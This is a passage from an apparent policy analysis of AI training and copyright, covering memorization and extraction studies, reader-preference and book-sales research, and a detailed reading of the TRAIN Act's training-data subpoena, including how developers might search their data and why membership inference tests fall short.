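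Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*. The tiny figure for his book is consistent with the result of Meta's expert, who could not get Llama to produce more than a short passage of any plaintiff's book. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Both results can be true, because the researchers added up many short passages rather than requiring one long one. Still, the results suggest that a court could reach different conclusions about two authors in the same lawsuit.

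This research does isolate the effect of training. When the researchers ran the same test on books published after Meta had trained the Llama models, they found only copyright notices and popular quotations. However, models learn famous passages from the many websites that repeat them, so leaving a book out of the training data would not remove every trace of it.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce eleven in-copyright books. They recovered 10 percent or less of the book in most experiments, but one model produced nearly all of two books.

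Litigants have also shown interest in a much larger number. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that leading models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book after some further training. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this measurement is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, which a capable model can produce by coincidence, and because the researchers did not repeat the test on books that the models could not have seen. In 24 of their 243 combinations of book and model, they reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent without finding any passage longer than 20 words. Cooper helped to develop the rival measures in the two studies above and so is not a neutral judge, but the objection is sound. Even Cooper accepts that some of the longer passages, up to about 460 words, are genuine.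 The headline percentage is not safe to cite until someone repeats the test on books that the models could not have seen.

Ordinary users see far less verbatim copying than researchers can extract. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. This is one party's figure, although OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. OpenAI also says it has over a billion users a week. At the rate its expert found, one conversation per user would still produce more than a thousand such cases every week.

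Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports comparable figures for Microsoft's chatbot. Among 8.2 million conversations, 24 responses matched at least 30 words of a book in the litigation. Overlap with news was more common, with 59,545 conversations (0.7 percent) sharing at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. But Copilot had looked up these articles to ground its answers, so the overlap is weak evidence about training. Microsoft stresses that the sample consists of conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites, which should make matches more likely. That is true of news, but it is much less clear why such conversations would contain passages from novels, so the low figure for books is weaker evidence than it appears that Copilot rarely reproduces them.

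Reproduction is probably a minor source of lost sales for most authors. Cooper and colleagues observe that there are easier ways to pirate a book. A legislator who wants to prevent reproduction could choose a narrower measure than a rule on all training, such as liability for the output, or liability for developers who leave many duplicates of a work in their training data, because duplication makes memorization more likely.

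### Whether readers prefer AI writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well AI writing might compete with human writing. Expert writers with graduate training and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT by continuing its training on each author's complete works.

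The table gives odds ratios. Above 1, readers favored the AI passage, and below 1, the human one.

| Readers | Judging | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | Match to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| 28 trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| 516 general readers | Match to the author's style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 |
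| 516 general readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' judgment. The researchers estimate that these writers would pick the fine-tuned passage for quality 58 percent of the time, and general readers 70 percent. The median cost was $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, but this excludes the work of turning raw output into a publishable novel.

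However, the human passages were also imitations, so nobody in the experiment chose between an AI passage and Han Kang's own prose. A preference between 450-word passages also may not predict which novel people buy. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better with instructions alone.

Of the studies of competition discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating what copyrighted books contribute, because the AI passages improved so much after training on them. But it isolates only the effect of that last step, since ChatGPT had already gone through its general training and the researchers did not test a model that had never learned from copyrighted books. Their results therefore support a rule about training a model to imitate a particular author more strongly than a rule about training in general. The amount of text made little difference within the range they tested, which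 suggests that a writer with a few books is about as exposed to this competition as a prolific one.

### What has happened to sales

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. The underlying study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), found that books containing AI text made up more than half of 2025 releases but were used less than other books. Consumers gained modestly from them. Authors who were active before large language models arrived released more books than before, and their output of books without AI held steady.

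In an earlier version, the economists made the stronger claim that AI had not displaced those authors. Their study is the best evidence against the claim that AI is driving writers out. But it is evidence about how many books authors write, and they can write as many as before while earning less from each.

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched each one to its daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 percent of the titles but earned only 11 percent of the revenue in their first months on sale. These books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026, and the most successful one took in $643,000.

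The most important finding for human authors is that, among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The researchers counted revenue from the first 90 days on sale, plus any preorders. Revenue per book rose by 35 percent in the eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, and where AI text appeared last and was least common. This is roughly what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from human ones.

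The evidence is still a correlation across eight genres that differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for both human and AI books before it fell, which does not fit steady displacement. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold, but this gap deserves less weight because the sample contains nothing from before 2023. The sample began nearly empty and then filled up with aging titles, so some of the gap could have appeared without AI.

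The detector may also have missed some AI-written novels, leaving them in the human group. In the 2025 writing experiment, an earlier version of the same tool flagged only 3 percent of the passages from fine-tuned models.

The paper is also disputed in *In re OpenAI*. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to stop the book authors from relying on it, contending that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the plaintiffs stopped relying on the paper, and Stein granted the unopposed motion in October 2026. He did not decide who had paid for the research or rule on any other evidence of market harm. OpenAI still presents the funding as fact. The paper's sales records are proprietary data from one of the five largest publishers, so outsiders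 can't easily check them. The funding dispute and the limited access to the data don't make the figures wrong, but a congressional committee would be wise to ask Amazon for its own sales figures.

Beyond books, Lam (2025) and a co-author studied creative goods with a difference-in-differences design, which supports a stronger causal claim because it compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They found that generative AI crowded out the production of other content but that the quality and variety of the goods on sale increased, so buyers can gain from a change that deprives some producers of their living.

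Plaintiffs in the news litigation can cite an internal OpenAI message. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, reports that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive." Turley's position gives his view weight, but he was writing about products, not training. A chatbot that looks up and summarizes this morning's article can replace a visit to the newspaper's site even if no model was trained on the paper's archive. OpenAI responds that the Times's business is "healthier than ever" and that other publishers' financial troubles began before ChatGPT.

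### Separating training from AI in general

The sales studies estimate how a market changes when generative AI arrives. None of them settles whether models trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright works would have had much the same effect, which is the causation question that dilution claims raise in court.

A researcher could get closer to an answer by repeating the blind comparison with a model trained on few copyrighted books. One such model is Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole in-copyright books. Cooper and colleagues used it to check their memorization results. If readers liked such a model's thrillers nearly as much as those of a similar model trained on many of them as well, a ban on unlicensed training would do little for thriller writers. A strong preference for the second model's thrillers would make the argument for market dilution far stronger.

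For now, lawmakers can reasonably conclude that AI-written books are taking a real share of sales in self-published genre fiction, and that fine-tuning on one author's work makes imitations of it much more convincing. They cannot infer from this how much income human authors would recover if developers needed permission to train. Some remedies, such as labeling, do not depend on that figure. None of the books in the Amazon sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, and Chakrabarty and colleagues speculate that readers would be less inclined to buy books they knew contained it. A labeling requirement could test this without changing the law on training.

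## The TRAIN Act subpoena and how it would work

A creator usually has trouble finding out whether a model was trained on her work. A songwriter, for example, might have written forty songs and assigned the copyrights to a small music publisher in return for royalties. She asks a music generator for a slow country song about a county fair, and the chorus it produces sounds a lot like one of hers. The company does not publish its training data, so she can't tell whether it trained on her song or whether slow country choruses just resemble each other.

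If a songwriter who suspects an AI company of training on her songs sued today, she would have to build her case on the resemblance between those songs and the AI's output. Music companies went to great lengths to show such similarities in their suits against Anthropic and against the music generators Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music industry backs new ‘TRAIN Act’ requiring transparency*. The TRAIN Act would add a section 514 to the Copyright Act that lets the songwriter find out before suing. At her request, a court clerk would order the company to disclose which of her songs it trained on. The bill's title calls this an administrative subpoena, although a court issues it. The sponsors modeled it on a subpoena that copyright owners already use against internet piracy.

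### Who would have to answer

The 2025 Senate bill defines a developer as a company, or a state or local government agency, that designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a generative AI model. To qualify, it must also curate the training data, train the model, or supervise either task. A streaming service that licenses a finished music generator and puts it in its app without changing the model would not qualify.

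Fine-tuning counts as substantial modification if it materially changes the model's functions or performance, so the songwriter may be dealing with two developers. Suppose one company trained a general music model and another fine-tuned it on country songs. The subpoena covers works "used by the developer to train" the model, so each company would presumably answer only for its own training. If the second company reports that it used none of her songs, the first may still have used all forty.

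The bill is less clear about data curators. The definition mentions a "third party training dataset curator," which suggests that the drafters wanted to cover organizations that assemble training data for others. But the definition requires a role in both the model and the data, so an organization that assembled a collection of songs but never built, owned or modified a model appears to fall outside it.

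The bill also exempts a "noncommercial end user" but does not define the term. Someone who types prompts into a generator for fun is clearly exempt. It is harder to classify a hobbyist who fine-tunes a free model on one singer's albums and posts the result online, because he makes no money from the model but has substantially modified it.

### What the songwriter files

The legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right under a copyright can request a subpoena, as can anyone the owner authorizes. The standard example of a beneficial owner is a creator who has transferred title in exchange for royalties, so the songwriter qualifies even though her publisher holds the copyrights. The publisher could also request one.

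She needs a "subjective good faith belief" that the company trained on at least one of her works. "Subjective" means she must honestly believe it, whether or not a reasonable person would agree. The chorus is more than enough. A songwriter who had heard nothing suspicious but sincerely believed the company had copied most of the music on the internet would probably qualify too.

She then files a subpoena, which she or her lawyer drafts, and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. The declaration states that she holds the belief, that she wants the records to determine whether the company used her works, and that she will use the records only to protect her rights. She does not have to attach a comparison of the two choruses or give any reason for her belief.

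If she honestly believes that one of her songs was used to train a model, the subpoena can cover every work she likely owns or controls, which in her case is forty songs. A large publisher could ask about hundreds of thousands of songs on the same basis.

The clerk checks the form of the subpoena and confirms that the copyright owner has properly signed and sworn the declaration. If the papers are in order, the clerk must promptly sign the subpoena and return it to the owner for delivery to the company. No judge reviews the request, and the company cannot oppose it beforehand. Chen, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls these rights of access to training data unprecedented. The main novelty is that owners can seek the data before suing, since plaintiffs can already obtain it in discovery after they sue.

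### What the company has to disclose

The company must "expeditiously" give her copies of the works it used, or records sufficient to identify them "with certainty." The bill sets no number of days. The ordinary federal rules for document subpoenas apply where the bill has no rule of its own. Under those rules, the subpoena sets a date for compliance, and the company can object or ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, for instance because the search would be unduly burdensome. A judge may become involved, but only once the two sides disagree.

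In a simple case, the songwriter might receive a spreadsheet that lists 23 of her 40 songs. It would have to identify the songs but not show where the company got them. That omission matters because, under Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, a developer that keeps a pirated copy can be liable where one that bought the work is not.

The subpoena covers only the requester's own works, because a separate clause provides that the request provision does not authorize a subpoena for works that someone else likely owns. The declaration she must swear is worded more broadly. It states that her purpose is to obtain copies or records of "the training material" used to train the model, in order to determine whether the company used her works. The bill defines training material as works or parts of works used for training, along with their annotations, and does not limit it to hers, so the declaration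 read alone would cover everything used to train the model.

The narrower reading is much more likely to prevail. The declaration only describes the songwriter's purpose, while the order to disclose refers back to the request for her own works. The sponsors' one-page summary, which Senator Peter Welch published, also supports this reading. But the songwriter drafts the subpoena, and the clerk, who checks only its form, might issue one that is too broad. The company would then have to ask a judge to narrow it. The sponsors could avoid this by limiting the declaration to training material that contains the requester's works.

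Music is more complicated because a recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and lyrics) and one in the sound recording, which often belongs to a record label. If the company trained on audio, the file containing the songwriter's melody is also the label's recording. Taken literally, the own-works clause might let the company withhold the file and even the record that identifies it. A court would probably still make the company name the song, because otherwise the bill would be useless to many songwriters. To get the audio itself, the songwriter might need the label to join her request.

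The bill forbids the songwriter to disclose what she receives to any other person "without proper authorization or consent," but does not specify whose. It has no express exception for her lawyer, an expert witness or the co-writer of a song. She would presumably need permission from the company or a judge before quoting the spreadsheet in a public complaint. She also could not tell other songwriters what she had found, although they could request their own subpoenas.

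### Refusals and bad-faith requests

If the company ignores the subpoena, the songwriter can ask the court to enforce it, and a judge can hold the company in contempt if it has no adequate excuse. Under the bill, failure to comply also creates a rebuttable presumption that the company "made copies of the copyrighted work," which means the court assumes it did unless the company proves otherwise.

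ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes this as a presumption "of infringement," which overstates it. Copying is only part of infringement, and a company that could not rebut the presumption could still argue that the copying was fair use. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the courts decided the training claims on fair use grounds, and the authors did not need a presumption to show that the companies had copied their books.

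The bill also does not specify how much evidence the company would need to rebut the presumption. Under the general federal rule on presumptions, it would only have to produce evidence from which a court could find that it did not copy the song. The songwriter would still have to persuade the court that it did. An engineer's sworn account of searching the training files might be enough, though a company able to provide one could presumably have answered the subpoena. It is unclear how many songs the presumption would cover if she had asked about forty, because the bill refers to "the copyrighted work" in the singular.

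If someone requests a subpoena in bad faith, the company can also ask the court that issued it to impose sanctions under Rule 11(c), the federal rule on penalties for abusive court filings. That rule normally gives the filer 21 days to withdraw the filing before the sanctions motion goes to the court, and it limits any penalty to what will deter a repeat. Withdrawal does little for a company that has already complied with the subpoena. The songwriter is unlikely to be penalized for an honest mistake, but a requester who swore to a belief she did not hold could also be prosecuted for perjury.

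### What she would still have to prove

Even if the spreadsheet confirms that the company trained on 23 of her songs, the company may not owe her anything. The subpoena reveals whether a developer used a work, not whether it had permission, and her publisher may have licensed some of the songs. To pursue a claim over the others, she or the publisher must register any that are unregistered and sue within the Copyright Act's three-year time limit, which the bill does not change.

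In the lawsuit, she has to show that she owns the rights and that the company copied the songs. The spreadsheet is strong evidence of the copying. The company then argues fair use, which it has the burden of proving, but she will need evidence of market harm, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked and the subpoena does not provide. If the generator reproduced enough of her chorus to infringe by itself, she has a separate and possibly stronger claim about the output.

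The main benefit is that she no longer has to sue on a guess that the company used her songs. A negative answer could be just as useful, because if the company has searched properly and used none of them, she can drop the matter for much less than a federal lawsuit would cost.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not require developers to keep records, although David Israelite, the head of the National Music Publishers' Association, credited it with "instituting precise record-keeping standards" in *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), from Senator Peter Welch's office. He was more accurate about the first version in *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024), from the same office, where he said that the process "necessitates" such standards. The process probably does require them, but Congress would have to write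 them.

A company that had deleted its files and logs after training could truthfully reply that it had nothing to disclose. Document subpoenas generally reach only what the recipient has or controls, so that reply would probably count as compliance and the presumption would not apply. The bill also doesn't require the company to swear to its answer or describe how it searched. The songwriter might find it hard to tell whether the company had not used the songs or no longer knew if it had.

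Other omissions help her. She would not have to register a song before asking about it. The bill sets no limit on the number of requests and no fee for making one, although the courts' ordinary filing charges might apply. It also has no cutoff date for older models. It would take effect on enactment and cover works that a developer has already used, so she could immediately ask about a model from 2022. However, the model's developer may never have organized its files by song, and the bill does not say how much work the developer must do to match them to her list.

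### How the text has changed since 2024

When Welch introduced the first version, S. 5379, his office already planned to reintroduce the bill the following year, the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Senate Introduces TRAIN Act to Enhance Transparency in AI Model Training* (2024). He introduced S. 2455 on July 24, 2025, eight days after the Senate hearing on AI training. Giella recounts that one witness, the novelist David Baldacci, had discovered that an AI system could generate storylines resembling his own, and said it felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had created. Like the songwriter, Baldacci had worked backward from the model's output.

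Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the House bill as H.R. 7209. It has the same wording as the Senate's 2025 bill, and both differ from the Senate's 2024 bill in several ways.

| | S. 5379 (2024) | S. 2455 (2025) and H.R. 7209 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Anyone who develops or deploys a generative model | Those who build, own or substantially modify one and also have a role in its data or training |
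| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counts as substantial modification if the effect is material |
| Noncommercial end users | No exemption | Exempt |
| Other people's works | No separate clause | Expressly excluded |
| Confidentiality | No duty | Requester may not pass on what she receives |
| Bad-faith requests | No specific sanctions | Sanctions under Rule 11(c) |
| Belief, issue by a clerk, presumption | Same | Same |

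Most of the changes protect developers and the companies that use their models. Under the 2024 text, the songwriter could have subpoenaed the streaming service that put someone else's generator in its app, though the service would probably have had no training records to give her. The changes also help explain the mismatch over training material. In 2025 the drafters added the clause that limits a subpoena to the requester's own works, but they kept the declaration's broader wording from 2024.

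The House bill has slowly gained sponsors. Laurel Lee joined in March 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as a new sponsor on July 21. That gives it two Democrats and two Republicans, the same balance as in the Senate. PRIA still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late November.

### Why the sponsors support it

Welch argues that owners should be able to find out whether their work was used to train a model, and "should get compensated if it was." The bill would do only the first, since it creates no right to payment. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, testified in November 2024 that creators' inability to find out was "absolutely" a concern. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also presents the bill mainly as a way for owners to learn whether their work was used.

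The Republican sponsors have different reasons for supporting the bill. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri accuses large technology companies of "stealing" creators' work. Moran calls AI a "powerful engine of creativity," and in *Congressman Moran, Congresswoman Dean Introduce Bipartisan TRAIN Act*, from his office, he describes the bill as being about transparency, "not picking winners or losers." Both men can support the bill because it does not change fair use, which probably helps explain its mix of sponsors.

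Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants to go further. Her draft *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* includes the same kind of subpoena and would also declare that unauthorized training is not fair use, according to a summary from her office. At an April 2026 meeting with more than 20 music artists, she said the Constitution guarantees creators the right to benefit from their works, according to *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Welch's office. The clause she cited gives Congress the power to grant such rights but doesn't guarantee them, so legislators decide how far they extend to AI training.

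### Why creative groups endorse it

Welch's office named 26 endorsers of the bill in July 2025. About two-thirds are from the music business, including record labels, publishers, songwriters' groups and the organizations that collect royalties for public performances. Their common complaint, as the royalty collector BMI points out, is that music creators cannot confirm whether a company used their work. The American Federation of Musicians told Congresswoman Madeleine Dean's office that the bill would "end the guessing game."

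Endorsers differ on what they expect to happen after the disclosure. SESAC, another royalty collector, praises an "efficient path to court." The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published works, welcomes a way to share information without infringement lawsuits. Both outcomes are possible, since an owner who knows that a developer used her work can sue or offer a license, and a developer that has just confirmed the use in writing may be more willing to discuss a license.

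The Authors Guild argues that authors have a right to know when a company copies their work into an AI system, and that they cannot enforce their copyrights unless they know. Its members are well placed to use the subpoena because book authors usually keep their copyrights or earn royalties from them.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists, gives broader reasons. Its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says that the law must protect intellectual property as AI develops, and that transparency would let the technology advance alongside the people whose creativity it depends on. *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 SAG-AFTRA and other unions also told the court in the OpenAI litigation that unlicensed training harms "the countless professionals behind the work." But many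 of those professionals could not request a subpoena themselves. A studio normally owns the copyright in a film, so an actor who suspected that a video model had learned from her performance would have to persuade the studio to request one.

The Recording Academy (2026), which awards the Grammys, promotes the TRAIN Act together with the NO FAKES Act and the CLEAR Act. The NO FAKES Act would give an actor a claim over an unauthorized digital replica, regardless of who owned the film. The TRAIN Act also has support outside entertainment. STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, endorsed the House bill partly because it wants scientific knowledge to remain traceable to its sources.

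The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, endorsed the 2024 bill but said it wanted to refine the text so that it sufficiently protected journalism. The Alliance is not on the 2025 or 2026 lists of endorsers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected in *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024) that Congress should not regulate conduct the courts may find legal.

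## Whether the TRAIN Act subpoena would achieve its purpose

The summary published by Senator Peter Welch presents the bill as a remedy for owners, "particularly small creators," who cannot find out whether a developer trained on their works. The subpoena would help them only if developers answered it correctly and without a long fight. The older subpoena that the sponsors copied gives some idea of how developers would respond. The accuracy of their answers would depend on how well they can search their own data.

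### The piracy subpoena

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields internet companies from liability for their users' infringement if the companies meet certain conditions, such as removing infringing files when a copyright owner complains. Section 512(h), which the Act added to the copyright statute, helps owners identify those users. Suppose someone uploads a pirated album to a hosting site under a false name. The record label files with the clerk of any federal district court a draft subpoena, its takedown notice identifying the album and the file to remove, and a sworn declaration that it wants the uploader's identity and will use it only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk signs the subpoena and the host must disclose the name. The TRAIN Act follows the same steps but requires no takedown notice.

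The record labels' trade group, the RIAA, made more than 3,000 subpoena requests under section 512(h) and filed almost 400 infringement suits, according to InternetNews' *Court Rejects DMCA Subpoena Process … Again*. It was pursuing people who traded songs directly between their own computers, so it sent the subpoenas to their internet providers. Verizon refused to name two subscribers, one of whom was offering about 800 sound files. In *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc*, Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) held that Verizon did not have to name them, because a valid request must include a takedown notice identifying material that the company can remove or block, and Verizon stored none of the songs.

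The Eighth Circuit adopted the same reading in *In re Charter Communications, Inc., Subpoena Enforcement Matter* (2005), in an opinion by Judge Bye. Charter, a cable company, had already given the RIAA its subscribers' names because the courts had declined to delay disclosure during the appeal. The Eighth Circuit sent the case back so that the lower court could order the RIAA to return the information and keep no record of it.

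The Ninth Circuit's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers* (2025) reached the same result for Cox, another internet provider. A film company wanted the names of 29 Cox subscribers whose connections had apparently been used to share its movie *Fall*. Only one subscriber objected, saying his Wi-Fi had no password, and Cox gave the company the other 28 names. A magistrate judge then concluded that the subpoena was invalid, on a ground that neither the subscriber nor the film company had raised. The appeals court sympathized with the company's complaint that it could not practically sue thousands of unnamed people, but left any wider remedy to Congress.

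Some owners have used the subpoena against critics. In 2020 a company called Bayside Advisory tried to identify a Twitter user who had mocked the private-equity billionaire Brian Sheth in six tweets with photos. Bayside registered its copyrights in the photos only after the tweets appeared. Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California, who later decided *Kadrey*, quashed the subpoena in *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter, Inc.* (2022). He ruled that Bayside had not made even a preliminary case for infringement, and that the user's interest in anonymity outweighed Bayside's interest in identifying him.

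Levy, in *Watch Tower's misuse of copyright to suppress criticism*, counted about 72 subpoenas that the Jehovah's Witnesses' Watch Tower society had served since 2017 to identify critics. None had led to an infringement suit against a person the subpoena identified. Levy is not neutral, because he represents one of the society's targets, but anyone can check his count against public court dockets. In July 2026 a federal court in New York upheld Watch Tower's subpoena for the name of someone who had posted a full archive of its texts, according to Goldman, in *Court Greenlights Jehovah's Witnesses' Unmasking of Online Critic*. Levy's statement that Watch Tower loses whenever it has to defend a subpoena in court is therefore out of date.

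### Which lessons carry over

The dispute over internet providers shows the risk of drafting a subpoena law too narrowly. It has no direct parallel here, because the TRAIN Act's subpoenas would go to developers, who usually hold the training data themselves. But Congress tied section 512(h) to material that a company could take down, and within five years the labels were fighting piracy in which the provider stored nothing. The TRAIN Act covers works used "to train" a generative model. A chatbot that looks up a song on a lyrics site to answer a question isn't training on it, so the subpoena would not reveal that use. Owners will learn less from the subpoena as developers rely more on such lookups.

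A TRAIN Act subpoena would mostly avoid the harm to anonymous critics, since it would produce a list of works rather than a person's name. But its sworn declaration would have the same weakness. Watch Tower had to swear that it would use the names only to protect its copyrights, and it could argue that it did so by getting its material taken down. A music publisher that wanted training records mainly to press for a settlement could also honestly swear that it would use them only to protect its copyrights.

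The biggest difference is that an AI developer has more to lose by complying. Goldman (2021), in *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers*, observed that services usually comply with section 512(h) subpoenas automatically. A hosting company that names an uploader gives up a customer, while a developer that confirms it trained on a song provides evidence against itself. For the songwriter's 23 songs, the ordinary minimum of statutory damages would be $17,250 if she had registered them in time and a court found the training unlawful. For a publisher with a large catalog, the minimum could be tens of millions of dollars.

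Developers with that much at stake will probably object. Chhabria allowed Twitter to object under a clause that the Senate bill repeats almost exactly. If a developer ignores a subpoena, the bill presumes that it copied the work. This penalty is unlikely to change developers' minds, since they would have to admit the same thing if they answered honestly. Contempt is a more serious threat, but only a judge can impose it.

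A developer that used thousands of the works may file motions for months, while one that used none has a strong incentive to answer quickly. The clerk of any federal district court can issue the subpoena, but the federal rules send disputes to the district where the recipient must comply, usually near its offices. A songwriter in Vermont might therefore need a lawyer in California to enforce a subpoena against a developer based there.

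### How a developer would search for one song

Under the TRAIN Act, a copyright owner asks about particular works, and the developer only has to look for those. A.B. 412, a California bill, would instead require developers to identify the registered works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes that bill in a June 2026 Techdirt article, arguing that developers cannot practically list the copyrighted works they train on. He points out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to compare the data with, and that people can register some works, such as proprietary software, without showing them to the public. This is a good objection to a duty to identify every owner's works, which the TRAIN Act would not impose.

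Suppose one of the songwriter's choruses contains the line "we rode the Ferris wheel till the county fair went dark." The developer's data includes a fan site's copy of the chorus, with "until" instead of "till."

The simplest search looks for the exact line. It finds nothing, because one word is different.

A better search uses an index of word sequences. The software lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, it looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. A collection of 4.6 trillion tokens takes only about 42 steps. The songwriter's line has nine runs of three consecutive words. Three of these contain "till," and the search finds the other six in the fan's version. It also finds two runs of five words, "we rode the Ferris wheel" and "the county fair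 went dark," which are much better evidence than a common phrase like "the Ferris wheel."

Fingerprints are designed to find near-duplicates. The two versions of the line contain 12 different three-word runs between them and share six, so they are 50 percent similar. Comparing every document this way would be slow, so the software uses a fixed formula to turn each run into a number and keeps only the smallest number from each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity. If the software repeats this with 128 formulas, about 64 of the results should match for these two lines. It only needs to store 128 numbers for each document. In a 200-word lyric with no repeated phrases, changing one word would leave the two versions 97 percent similar. Many developers already compute such fingerprints to remove duplicates before training.

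Researchers have built searches of this kind at the necessary scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes text written by a model and finds word-for-word matches in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data within seconds. *Infini-gram* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), the earlier work behind it, reports indexing 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single 128-core machine, using roughly 10 terabytes of disk space. Training a model on that much text takes far more resources. OLMoTrace, however, searches a well-organized public collection. A company whose data is scattered over several years of old systems would have to gather it first, which could easily take longer than the search.

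The bill makes the search harder than necessary because it does not require the songwriter to supply her lyrics. If she lists only titles, the developer has to find the lyrics itself, and a title like "County Fair" could belong to dozens of songs. If the bill required a copy of each work, she could provide it with very little effort.

The bill also does not specify how long a match has to be. It covers "any portion" of a work, but short phrases match by coincidence, the same problem Cooper identified in the memorization research. If one developer reports only matches of 50 words or more and another reports matches of 10 or more, they could honestly give the songwriter different answers about the same chorus.

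Sound recordings need acoustic fingerprints, which phone apps use to name a song from a few seconds of audio. These are good at recognizing a particular recording but may miss a cover, even though the songwriter has rights in the melody and lyrics of both versions.

### Deleted, purchased and synthetic data

A developer that has deleted its text files may still have a list of web addresses, the fingerprints it used to remove duplicates, or a note that it used a public collection such as Books3. If others still have the same version of that collection, anyone can check whether it includes a particular novel. Fingerprints can also identify a book if the owner supplies a copy and the developer still has the software that made them. But a court might not treat a bare list of fingerprints as a record that identifies a work "with certainty." A developer that does not want to answer a subpoena is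 still safest if it deletes everything before a dispute is foreseeable.

Purchased data is easier to handle. If the vendor delivered the files, the developer can search them like any others, even if the vendor never listed their contents. If the files stayed on the vendor's servers, the subpoena's reach may depend on whether the contract entitles the developer to obtain them, because a document subpoena generally covers records that the recipient has a legal right to obtain.

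Synthetic data is the hardest case. Some developers have one model rewrite web pages or books, and then train another on the rewritten text. A search of that text for the songwriter's lines may find nothing, even if the first model rewrote her chorus. It is also unclear whether the developer "used" her song to train the second model if the training text contained only a paraphrase. The songwriter could also ask about the first model, but another company may have built it. For the subpoena to cover these cases, Congress would have to extend the definition of training material to include the works used to make synthetic data.

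### Why outsiders cannot find out for themselves

The songwriter would not need the subpoena if she could test the model herself, using a method called membership inference. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so if the probability of her lyrics is high enough, the tester guesses that they were in the training data. But a model also assigns a high probability to clichés, whether or not it was trained on the song that contains them. And her song may have appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, which would have very little effect on the model.

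*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat random guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a more powerful method, which involves training many comparison models with and without particular texts. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, this method would still identify the training text less than 70 percent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A songwriter could not afford the method, and it requires the probabilities a model assigns to words, which many commercial chatbots do not reveal.

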